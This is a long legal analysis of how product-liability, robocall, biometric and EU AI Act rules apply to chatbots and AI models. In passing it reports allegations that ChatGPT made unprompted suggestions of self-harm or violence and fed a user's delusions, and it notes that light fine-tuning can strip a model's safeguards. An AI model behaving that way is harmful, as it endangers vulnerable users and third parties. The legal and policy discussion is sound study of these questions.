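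In *Order Re* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition on 3 February and brought together twelve suits, including Raine. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father opposed it. The court put all twelve suits on hold until a judge took charge of them and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime, so it did not then decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In May, the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still treated applying defect analysis to a generative model as an unresolved difficulty.

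Some related cases are proceeding separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his estate sued OpenAI in federal court. Courthouse News reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that suit in favour of the state proceedings because he doubted they would resolve it. The same month a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who had used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegation that OpenAI suspended his account over weapons-related activity and restored it after a human review. Strict liability can protect bystanders as well as users, but courts have mostly applied it to physical injury, and much of her harm was to her reputation and peace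 of mind.

### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, and has ten counts. Four are under the state's consumer protection statute, and two are for strict liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. The others are for negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance. Public nuisance is also at issue in Californian litigation over model testing.

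Florida argues its design-defect claim under both of the usual tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, it alleges that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm or violence, or to cause behavioural addiction in teenagers. Under the risk-utility test, it alleges that ChatGPT's risks outweigh its benefits, and it includes among those risks human extinction, which Altman himself has warned about. It says that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and followed its scientists' advice on safety testing.

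Parts of the state's case against OpenAI are hard to fit into product liability. A warning about future AI systems is weak evidence that today's chatbot is defective, and "listening to scientists" describes a better process, not an alternative design that a jury could compare with the real one. A strict liability claim also normally belongs to the injured person, but here the state seeks damages for harm to the general public. OpenAI could contest this even if a court accepts that software is a product. The consumer protection counts avoid both problems because they concern what OpenAI told people and apply to services as well as goods.

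OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions because the complaint refers to the federal children's privacy statute. Florida replied in July that it was suing only under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The return to state court matters for the product question because Florida's appeals courts can rule authoritatively on state law, while Conway, as a federal judge, was applying it as she understood it.

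On 28 September, Florida asked for an order to halt OpenAI's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the order would bar OpenAI from developing models without safeguards from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The restriction on development goes well beyond the usual remedy in product liability, which is compensation for an injury that has already happened.

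### Section 230, free speech and other defences

Section 230, which was not tested in the Meta housing case, shields platforms only from liability for other people's content. A chatbot's developer trains and operates the software that composes each answer, and the statute counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as its provider. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it does not cover generative AI. Section 230 would be a more plausible defence where a chatbot repeats a passage from someone else's web page.

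Design claims can avoid Section 230. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Their claim concerned a feature of the app, not anything Snap had published for others.

Character Technologies instead relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awards. The two defences are hard to combine, because a developer that presents an answer as its own protected expression can hardly say that someone else provided it.

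Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, just as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of its customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared the chatbots with video games characters and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together are like them. She left the question for later in the case, which settled before she answered it. The free speech group FIRE had wanted an appeals court to take up the question immediately, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about new expressive technologies influence later law and that delay discourages speech.

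FIRE has a point about early decisions. If a higher court holds that chatbot output is protected speech, claims about what a chatbot told someone will be much harder to win, while claims about age checks or addictive features will be less affected.

OpenAI is pressing these arguments in three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company says that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The defence about crime does not depend on whether software is a product. American courts have long been reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a customer's deliberate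 crime, whether the product was a knife or a map.

Plaintiffs can also avoid the question of whether software is a product by suing for negligence, which applies to services too but requires proof of carelessness. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### What the new EU directive changes

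In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. It keeps the basic test of the 1985 directive, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but changes many of the related rules.

| Matter | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Movables and electricity (Article 2) | Also software and digital manufacturing files (Article 4) |
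| Harm | Death, injury, and damage above €500 to private property (Article 9) | Adds medically recognised psychological harm and loss of private data, and drops the €500 threshold (Article 6) |
| Later defects | The maker escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it put the product into circulation (Article 7) | The maker remains liable for defects from updates, or from missing safety updates, while it controls the product (Article 11) |
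| Evidence | The claimant proves the damage, the defect and the link between them (Article 4) | Courts can order disclosure (Article 9) and must presume some facts (Article 10) |
| Final time limit | Ten years | Ten years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear (Article 17) |

Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and to judge the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control. A toaster leaves the manufacturer's control early. A developer keeps control of a chatbot that it runs on its own servers and can change at any time, so it cannot defend an unsafe answer by showing that the original version was safe.

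Article 8 makes a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control liable as a manufacturer. This could cover a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, but the directive does not specify how much fine-tuning is substantial. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects.

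Article 10 has several presumptions. A court must presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order,
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm.

The court must presume causation where the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. A further presumption is the most directly relevant to machine learning, although it names no technology. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

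Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

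### The AI liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission had proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022, alongside the new product directive. It would have helped people suing under national fault rules, for example over discrimination by a hiring system. Under it, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output.

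In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it did so later that year. People who suffer discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses must still rely on national law and its ordinary rules of proof, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover these harms. Critics had thought the proposal unnecessary alongside that directive and the EU AI Act.

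### One wrong dose under three laws

Suppose a doctor prescribes Tomas a weekly medicine. He loses the leaflet and asks a general-purpose chatbot, which tells him to take it every day. He spends two weeks in hospital and loses €3,000 in wages. His employer misses a deadline because of his absence and loses a contract worth €20,000.

Tomas would probably lose under the 1985 directive. He would first have to persuade a court that an online service is a movable. The developer would then cite the horseradish case, since a wrong instruction about a medicine closely resembles a wrong instruction about a poultice. If he overcame both objections, he would have to prove a defect in a system whose design documents he had never seen, and the developer could answer that a later update caused the fault.

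The 2024 directive removes most of these obstacles. The chatbot is software and therefore a product. Tomas can show his saved conversation and his hospital records, which should make his claim plausible enough for a court to order the developer to disclose its tests and incident reports. If the model is too complex for him to prove how the error arose, he can rely on the presumption for difficult cases. In states that allow it, the developer could invoke a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered at the time, but language models are well known to give false answers.

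The horseradish case remains a problem for Tomas. According to the new directive's recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The developer could argue that its chatbot merely supplied information. Tomas has the better argument, because nobody wrote the wrong answer in advance. The software generated it while working as the developer had built it to, much as a faulty dosage calculator produces a wrong number. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

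The case could also depend on timing, since the new rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the recitals, a substantial modification, including one made through an update or learning, counts as placing a new product on the market. A chatbot released in November 2026 would therefore stay under the old law until it was substantially modified. Developers replace their models so often that chatbots should not stay under the old law for long.

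In the United States, the result would depend on the state and on how Tomas's lawyers framed the claim. If they argued that the app's answer was wrong, the developer would cite the mushroom book and the exception in *Garcia* for ideas. A better argument would be that the app lacked a feature to check doses against a reliable database and that its confident tone invited trust. The lawyers could also compare the app to an aeronautical chart, which people use as an instrument rather than read for its ideas. If the claim survived a motion to dismiss, they could demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which generally gives claimants more information than disclosure under the EU directive will.

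The developer would also point to its warnings. In a suit over medical advice, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT was never meant to replace a healthcare provider and that its terms tell users not to rely on it alone, according to scenarica in *The Warning Label*. A plaintiff could reply with posts, reproduced in Florida's complaint, in which OpenAI allegedly promoted ChatGPT for managing one's health. A warning in the terms of service counts for less if the advertising encourages the use it warns against. The new EU directive requires courts to consider any reasonably foreseeable use, and asking a chatbot about medicine is clearly foreseeable. Tomas might still receive less money under either system because he ignored the printed label on the box.

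| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive | American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Uncertain | Yes | In part, under *Garcia*; undecided in most states |
| Does a wrong answer count as a defect? | Probably not | Probably | Only if the claimant ties it to the design or a missing warning |
| Help with proof | None | Disclosure and presumptions | Extensive pre-trial discovery |
| Tomas's injury and wages | Covered, if he proves his case | Covered | Covered, if he proves his case |
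| The employer's lost contract | Not covered | Not covered | Generally not covered |

### Judges or legislators

American courts moved faster. Conway ruled seven months after Garcia sued, while the new directive will apply more than four years after the Commission proposed it. Her ruling also covered past conduct, as judge-made law usually does, whereas the directive will not help anyone injured by a chatbot released before it applies. Dickinson and Frazier, who want courts to adapt general law case by case, could reasonably cite *Garcia* as an example.

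But the ruling has little authority beyond the case. Defendants can settle the claims they expect to lose and fight the others, so the law may develop from an unrepresentative set of cases. Chatbot developers and their insurers cannot tell whether the developers face strict liability in Ohio or Texas. California's coordinated proceedings and Florida's suit are more likely to produce appellate decisions, but each decision would bind only one state's courts. Pending bills in Congress also include liability clauses.

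The EU has settled that software counts as a product in all 27 member states, but courts must still decide what safety people are entitled to expect from a general-purpose chatbot, because the test for a defect is an open-ended standard, as it is in the United States. National courts may refer hard questions to the Court of Justice, but an answer can take a year or more. EU law is therefore much clearer about who may sue and how to prove a claim than about when a chatbot is defective.

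Neither approach covers pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Examples would be the employer's lost contract, or a fine Tomas had to pay because the chatbot gave him the wrong tax deadline. American courts generally leave such losses to contract law, and both EU directives exclude them. Both exclusions were deliberate, partly to keep one mistake from exposing a manufacturer to unlimited claims, so machine learning has not bypassed the law here. The exclusions matter more for chatbots than for power tools, however, because much of the advice people ask chatbots for concerns money, contracts and work.

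For those losses, claimants must rely on older law. A paying customer may sue for breach of contract, subject to the limits in the developer's terms. Consumer protection statutes help if the company made misleading claims, and Florida's lets the state seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Fault-based claims vary widely in Europe. French law generally allows recovery of pure economic loss, while the main German provision on negligence excludes it. The AI liability directive would have made some of these claims easier to prove but would not have changed which losses national law compensates.

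## Statutes that name a technology: robocalls and biometric data

Two American statutes, both older than today's AI systems, name the technology they regulate. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls made with autodialers and calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 restricts scans of listed body parts. Both let individuals sue for fixed sums, so courts have often had to interpret the technical terms.

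### The autodialer

When Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, it was concerned about machines that made up telephone numbers and called them. The act defines an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, as equipment that can "store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. A sequential generator counts upwards, so an autodialer that uses one can call every line in a hospital one after another. Nobody may use an autodialer to call a cellphone without the owner's consent, except in an emergency. A person who receives an unlawful call can claim $500, or up to three times that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

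Marketers later moved to software that dials numbers from a stored list of customers or likely buyers. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, treated such software as an autodialer, and courts disagreed for years about whether it was one.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court settled whether the words about a number generator apply to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". If they applied only to "produce", any equipment that stores numbers and dials them would be an autodialer. Noah Duguid kept receiving texts about log-ins to a Facebook account, although he had never had one. Facebook had his number in a database and sent the texts automatically.

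The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. It reasoned that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, and that Duguid's reading would have classified virtually every modern cellphone as an autodialer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that this reading would "take a chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had chosen a scalpel, as Law&Crime reported. When Duguid argued that number generators were becoming obsolete, the Court replied that it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology".

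Some plaintiffs then argued that the statute covers a dialler that uses a number generator to choose the order in which it calls a stored list. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected this, holding that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves. A company whose model picks the 5,000 people on its list most likely to answer at dinner time is therefore not using an autodialler.

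Whether callers have bypassed the definition depends on what Congress wanted to prevent. The Court thought Congress was targeting calls to emergency lines and blocked switchboards, and the definition still covers the machines that cause them. But Congress also recorded in the act that people consider automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, whoever makes them, and the definition now misses most of that problem.

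### The artificial voice

The TCPA separately prohibits calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without consent, whatever equipment dialled the number. Shanor points out in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that this ban survived *Duguid*. The act does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded".

The Ninth Circuit was the first court to connect the phrase with AI, in *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), a case about text messages. Lucine Trim, who had received mass marketing texts, argued that they used a prerecorded voice because "voice" can mean any form of expression. She added that "artificial" would be redundant if "voice" covered only sound. The court rejected her claim and said that an artificial voice is a sound that originates from artificial intelligence and resembles a human voice. This definition was a side remark, since the texts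 made no sound.

In February 2024 the FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that the ban covers AI-generated voices, including clones of real people. It reasoned that these voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". The FCC added that the law has no exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent, which matters for AI systems that hold a conversation. Nobody who commented on the question opposed the FCC's conclusion.

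The FCC could apply the term "artificial voice" to speech from a language model without an amendment or a new interpretation, because speech synthesisers existed in 1991 and a model's voice is artificial in the same ordinary sense. The same act defines an autodialer by how the equipment works internally, whereas "artificial voice" describes a feature of the call. A caller can replace the number generator with a stored list and ring just as many people, but replacing the human speaker with a model always produces an artificial voice.

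### What courts have done since 2025

For years many federal trial courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that trial courts must interpret the act for themselves and owe the agency only "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, 2025). The dispute concerned the FCC's view that "fax machine", another technology the act names, excludes online fax services.

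The AI-voice ruling has faced little challenge so far. The best-known case began two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, when a political consultant, Steve Kramer, sent voters calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to "save" their vote for November. According to the federal district court's decision in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), one company had placed 9,581 of these calls by 7:12 that evening. The League and three voters sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls.

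The companies did not deny that the voice was artificial. They argued that the FCC's rules let political campaigns make such calls to landlines without consent. In March 2025 Judge Steven McAuliffe answered that even exempt calls must give people a proper way to opt out. The message in this case told recipients to call the private number of a former state Democratic leader, which Kramer had also used as his false caller ID. The judge mentioned the AI ruling only in a footnote.

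Kramer never responded to the suit. In October 2025, four months after *McLaughlin*, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found him liable based on the statute's text, without citing the AI ruling. She recommended $7,500 for each of the three voters, $500 of which was the basic TCPA award before trebling. McAuliffe accepted her report, according to The Center Square. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

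This is weak evidence that the AI ruling will survive without binding force, because nobody contested the point. Kramer's message was also a recording, so the word "prerecorded" would have covered it even if an actor had imitated the president. A call in which a model composes its speech live would be a harder test. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a class action in Texas that might provide one, against law firms accused of finding clients through AI-generated calls.

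Courts have used their new freedom mostly on text messages, and they disagree. A federal court in Georgia looked at the question with "fresh eyes" after *McLaughlin* and held that "telephone call" must mean what it meant before texting existed, according to *TCPA Tracker* (2026). Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not ‘telephone calls’* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit also ruled in July that people cannot sue over unwanted texts under the act's do-not-call provision. A month earlier, a Pennsylvania court had ruled the opposite way on the same provision, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026).

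Even a judge who reads the act as people understood it in 1991 would probably find that it covers AI voices, because "artificial voice" already had a meaning that fits them. Texts are a harder case under that reading, since "telephone call" did not obviously include a written message. The provision's verbs may cause more trouble for AI voices, because it covers someone who makes or initiates a call "using" an artificial or prerecorded voice. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that texts are calls, but that a text containing a video is not made "using" a prerecorded voice if the recipient has to press play, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026). Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a 2025 decision that a recording played partway through a live operator's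 call was lawful. A company could cite that decision if live operators opened its calls before an AI voice took over.

The FCC can also weaken the ban directly, since Congress gave it power to exempt calls. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political groups call cellphones with AI voices without prior consent. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of deepfakes imitating recognisable voices. Schenck (2026), in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*, reported that one FCC commissioner predicted a "tsunami of robocalls". An FCC spokesperson told Reuters that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

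### Face geometry and photographs

Illinois passed its biometric law after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint, left customers unsure who would get their data. A private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, and obtain a written release, before it collects a "biometric identifier". The act lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry as identifiers, and states that photographs are not. A second category, "biometric information", excludes anything derived from items excluded from the first, such as photographs.

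The drafters seem to have pictured a customer standing at a scanner. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature instead worked from photographs that users had uploaded. It compared each face with stored numerical templates of the uploader's friends to suggest a name. Facebook argued that a template computed from a photograph is information derived from a photograph, which the act excludes.

Judge James Donato rejected the argument in 2016, reasoning that "photographs" meant paper prints. This was a reinterpretation, since few people in 2008 would have said that a digital camera did not take photographs. A year later, in a case against Google, Judge Edmond Chang reached the same result with a better argument. He reasoned that an identifier is a set of measurements of the face, and that the act applies whether a company takes them from a living person or from a picture. On his reading, the act covers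 a scan of a photograph but not the photograph itself, so both words keep their accepted meaning.

In *Patel v Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, so users could sue without having lost money. The court also let them proceed as a class. Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine for the police, raised the photograph defence again and lost in 2022. It also argued that the First Amendment protected its work.

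| Company | Data at issue | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Templates from users' photographs | $650 million |
| Google | Templates in Google Photos | $100 million |
| TikTok | Face data from videos, with other privacy claims | $92 million |
| BNSF Railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million, after a $228 million judgment |
| Clearview AI | Templates from scraped photographs | A 23 per cent stake in the company |

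Clearview settled with the class in shares because it did not have enough cash. In a separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

The word "geometry" may prove harder to defend than the exclusion of photographs. Early systems measured distances such as the gap between the eyes, whereas a neural network learns from examples which patterns of pixels distinguish one person from another, and the numbers it produces need not correspond to any feature a person could name. Facebook argued in 2018 that its software did not measure facial geometry. Donato left the question to a jury, and the case settled before trial. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit accepted a narrower defence, rejecting the claim of a man who had no Facebook account because the temporary "face signature" the company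 had computed from his friends' pictures could not identify him.

### The right to sue

The Illinois act lets anyone "aggrieved" claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that a person need not show any harm beyond the violation. Texas has had a biometric statute with a very similar list of identifiers since 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The first suit under it, filed against Meta in 2022, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement. The Texas wording was adequate all along, so the thirteen years without a suit probably had more to do with who could sue than with how legislators had described the technology. Rite Aid's customers could not sue under Section 5, which the FTC used in its facial recognition case against the company.

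The fixed damages became outdated faster than the technical terms. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about fingerprint readers at the White Castle restaurant chain, that a new violation occurs with every scan. An employee who clocks in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year for four years scans a finger 2,000 times and could claim $2 million at $1,000 a scan. White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. The court noted that judges have discretion over damages and suggested that legislators reconsider the policy.

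The Illinois legislature amended the Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, so an employee who could have claimed $1,000 for each scan can claim only $1,000 in total. The legislature did not change the list of identifiers or the exclusion of photographs. Federal judges in Illinois then disagreed about whether the limit covers scans made before the amendment.

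### Ohm's case for letting laws expire

Paul Ohm, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, argued in 2010 that obsolescence can be a merit in surveillance law. A 1986 statute let the police record the numbers dialled on a telephone line after making only a minimal showing to a judge. In 2001 the Patriot Act rewrote it in neutral words that also covered the addressing information of internet traffic. Ohm objected that neutral wording extends old rules to new technology that may reveal far more about people, without anyone debating whether the rules still make sense. A technology-specific law is more like one with an expiry date, because the legislature has to decide again when the technology changes.

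The *Duguid* ruling made the autodialer definition nearly obsolete in a single day, which makes it a good test of whether legislatures update such definitions. Rappler reported that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo immediately condemned the ruling, and that it prompted calls for Congress to update the law. Congress did not change the definition in the next four years, and a 2024 House bill that would have widened it expired with that Congress. Florida's legislature passed a broader state law within months of the ruling, then narrowed it in 2023 after a wave of lawsuits.

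Illinois fits Ohm's account no better, because its legislators acted when the law was working too forcefully, not when it had stopped working. Employers facing enormous claims had a strong reason to lobby for a change. Unwanted texts only mildly annoy each person who receives them, while the companies that send them benefit from the current definition. Ohm's mechanism should therefore work best where an outdated statute leaves a powerful group worse off. That is true of police whose powers don't extend to a new technology, but seldom of a business that a restriction no longer covers.

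His worry about skipped debates does apply to artificial voices. The 1991 consent rule now covers calls that an AI voice makes for a person who cannot speak, a use Congress never considered. The FCC applied the rule to all AI-generated calls in February 2024, six months before it proposed to define them, require callers to disclose them, and protect beneficial uses of the technology.

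## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates a single technology, but the European Commission designed it to be neutral among AI techniques and products. The Commission called the framework "future-proof" when it proposed the law in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had not considered. In July 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force, legislators had to amend it.

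### Uses instead of techniques

The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions and is built with a technique listed in an annex. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list by delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The list was broad enough to include fairly ordinary statistical software, and the Council and the AI industry wanted a narrower definition.

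The proposal's duties depended on a system's "intended purpose" rather than its technique. The intended purpose was the use that the provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and border control. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to check its training data, document how the system works, test its accuracy and let a person oversee it. Providers of most other software would have no new duties.

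The Commission took this approach from EU product safety law, where it works well. The manufacturer of a lift knows what the lift is for and can test it for that use before selling it.

### A model without a purpose

Suppose a developer sells access to a large language model as a tool for working with text. One customer uses it to build a poetry app, and another uses it to build software that ranks job applicants. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the developer would have had almost no duties, because it had not specified a high-risk purpose. The company that built the hiring software would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including vouching for training data it had never seen and correcting bias in a model it could not inspect. The duties would have fallen on the company least able to carry them out, even though nobody had tried to avoid the law.

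Member states had noticed the problem before ChatGPT, because OpenAI had offered its GPT-3 model to other companies since 2020. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so the text reflects that earlier discussion. It would have extended the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but only once the Commission had worked out how to adapt those duties. A provider could have avoided them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith, so its own statement of purpose would still have decided which duties applied. The Council also dropped the annex of techniques and limited the definition of AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based methods.

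Parliament had more time to react. In June 2023 it proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models and register them. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament also moved its definition of AI close to the OECD's, which lists no techniques.

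### The argument over neutrality

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to stricter duties for the most capable models. They argued that such duties would abandon technology neutrality, since "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made the same argument. France and Germany also had young domestic model developers to protect.

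Others used neutrality to argue for a narrower law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that the broad definition covered systems that needed no regulation, and wanted the Act to focus on uninterpretable machine learning. That would not have been neutral, because it would have treated two AI techniques differently. EU institutions, companies and campaigners all endorsed neutrality without defining it. Companies tended to mean that the law should leave room for innovation, and civil society groups that it should keep protecting people as the technology changed.

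The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The compromise kept the use-based risk categories and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

The objectors were right that the chapter on general-purpose models departs from neutrality, but it also did the most to keep the Act from being outdated from the start. Without the chapter, the most capable systems would have had some of the lightest duties. Both the broad definition of AI, which is neutral, and the chapter, which covers one kind of model, extended the Act's reach. Asking whether a provision widens or narrows the law's scope as the technology changes therefore helps in judging whether it will last.

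### The final text

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition no longer relies on an annex of techniques. The recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so a simple points table for loans falls outside the Act, though it still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR.

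The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

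Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that changes as the field advances. To make this standard workable, the Act sets a fixed threshold and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

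Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

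The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
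- the number of registered end users

The threshold is thus a rule that a developer can contest, backed by a standard that can catch a small but dangerous model.

### Who can update what

The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, so they let the Commission change it by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can amend Annex XIII the same way. It can also add new high-risk uses to the Act's list, but only within the eight existing areas, none of which obviously covers companion chatbots. It cannot add to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Article 112 requires it to consider every year whether either list needs changing, and to review the whole Act every four years from 2029. If it concludes that the prohibited practices need changing, it can only propose legislation.

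A code of practice adds detail to the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter contains few fixed numbers and instead requires developers to set out in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and to revisit their assessments as their models change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

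The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative numerical test that the Act lacks. Under this test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Weather and chess models do not count, however much computation they use, because they cannot perform a wide range of tasks.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A business that fine-tunes the model on its customer emails with 10^21 FLOP uses 1/20,000 of that amount. This test is more precise than the new Product Liability Directive's test of "substantial" modification, but a small amount of extra training, far below the threshold, can remove a model's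 safeguards. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them without asking Parliament.

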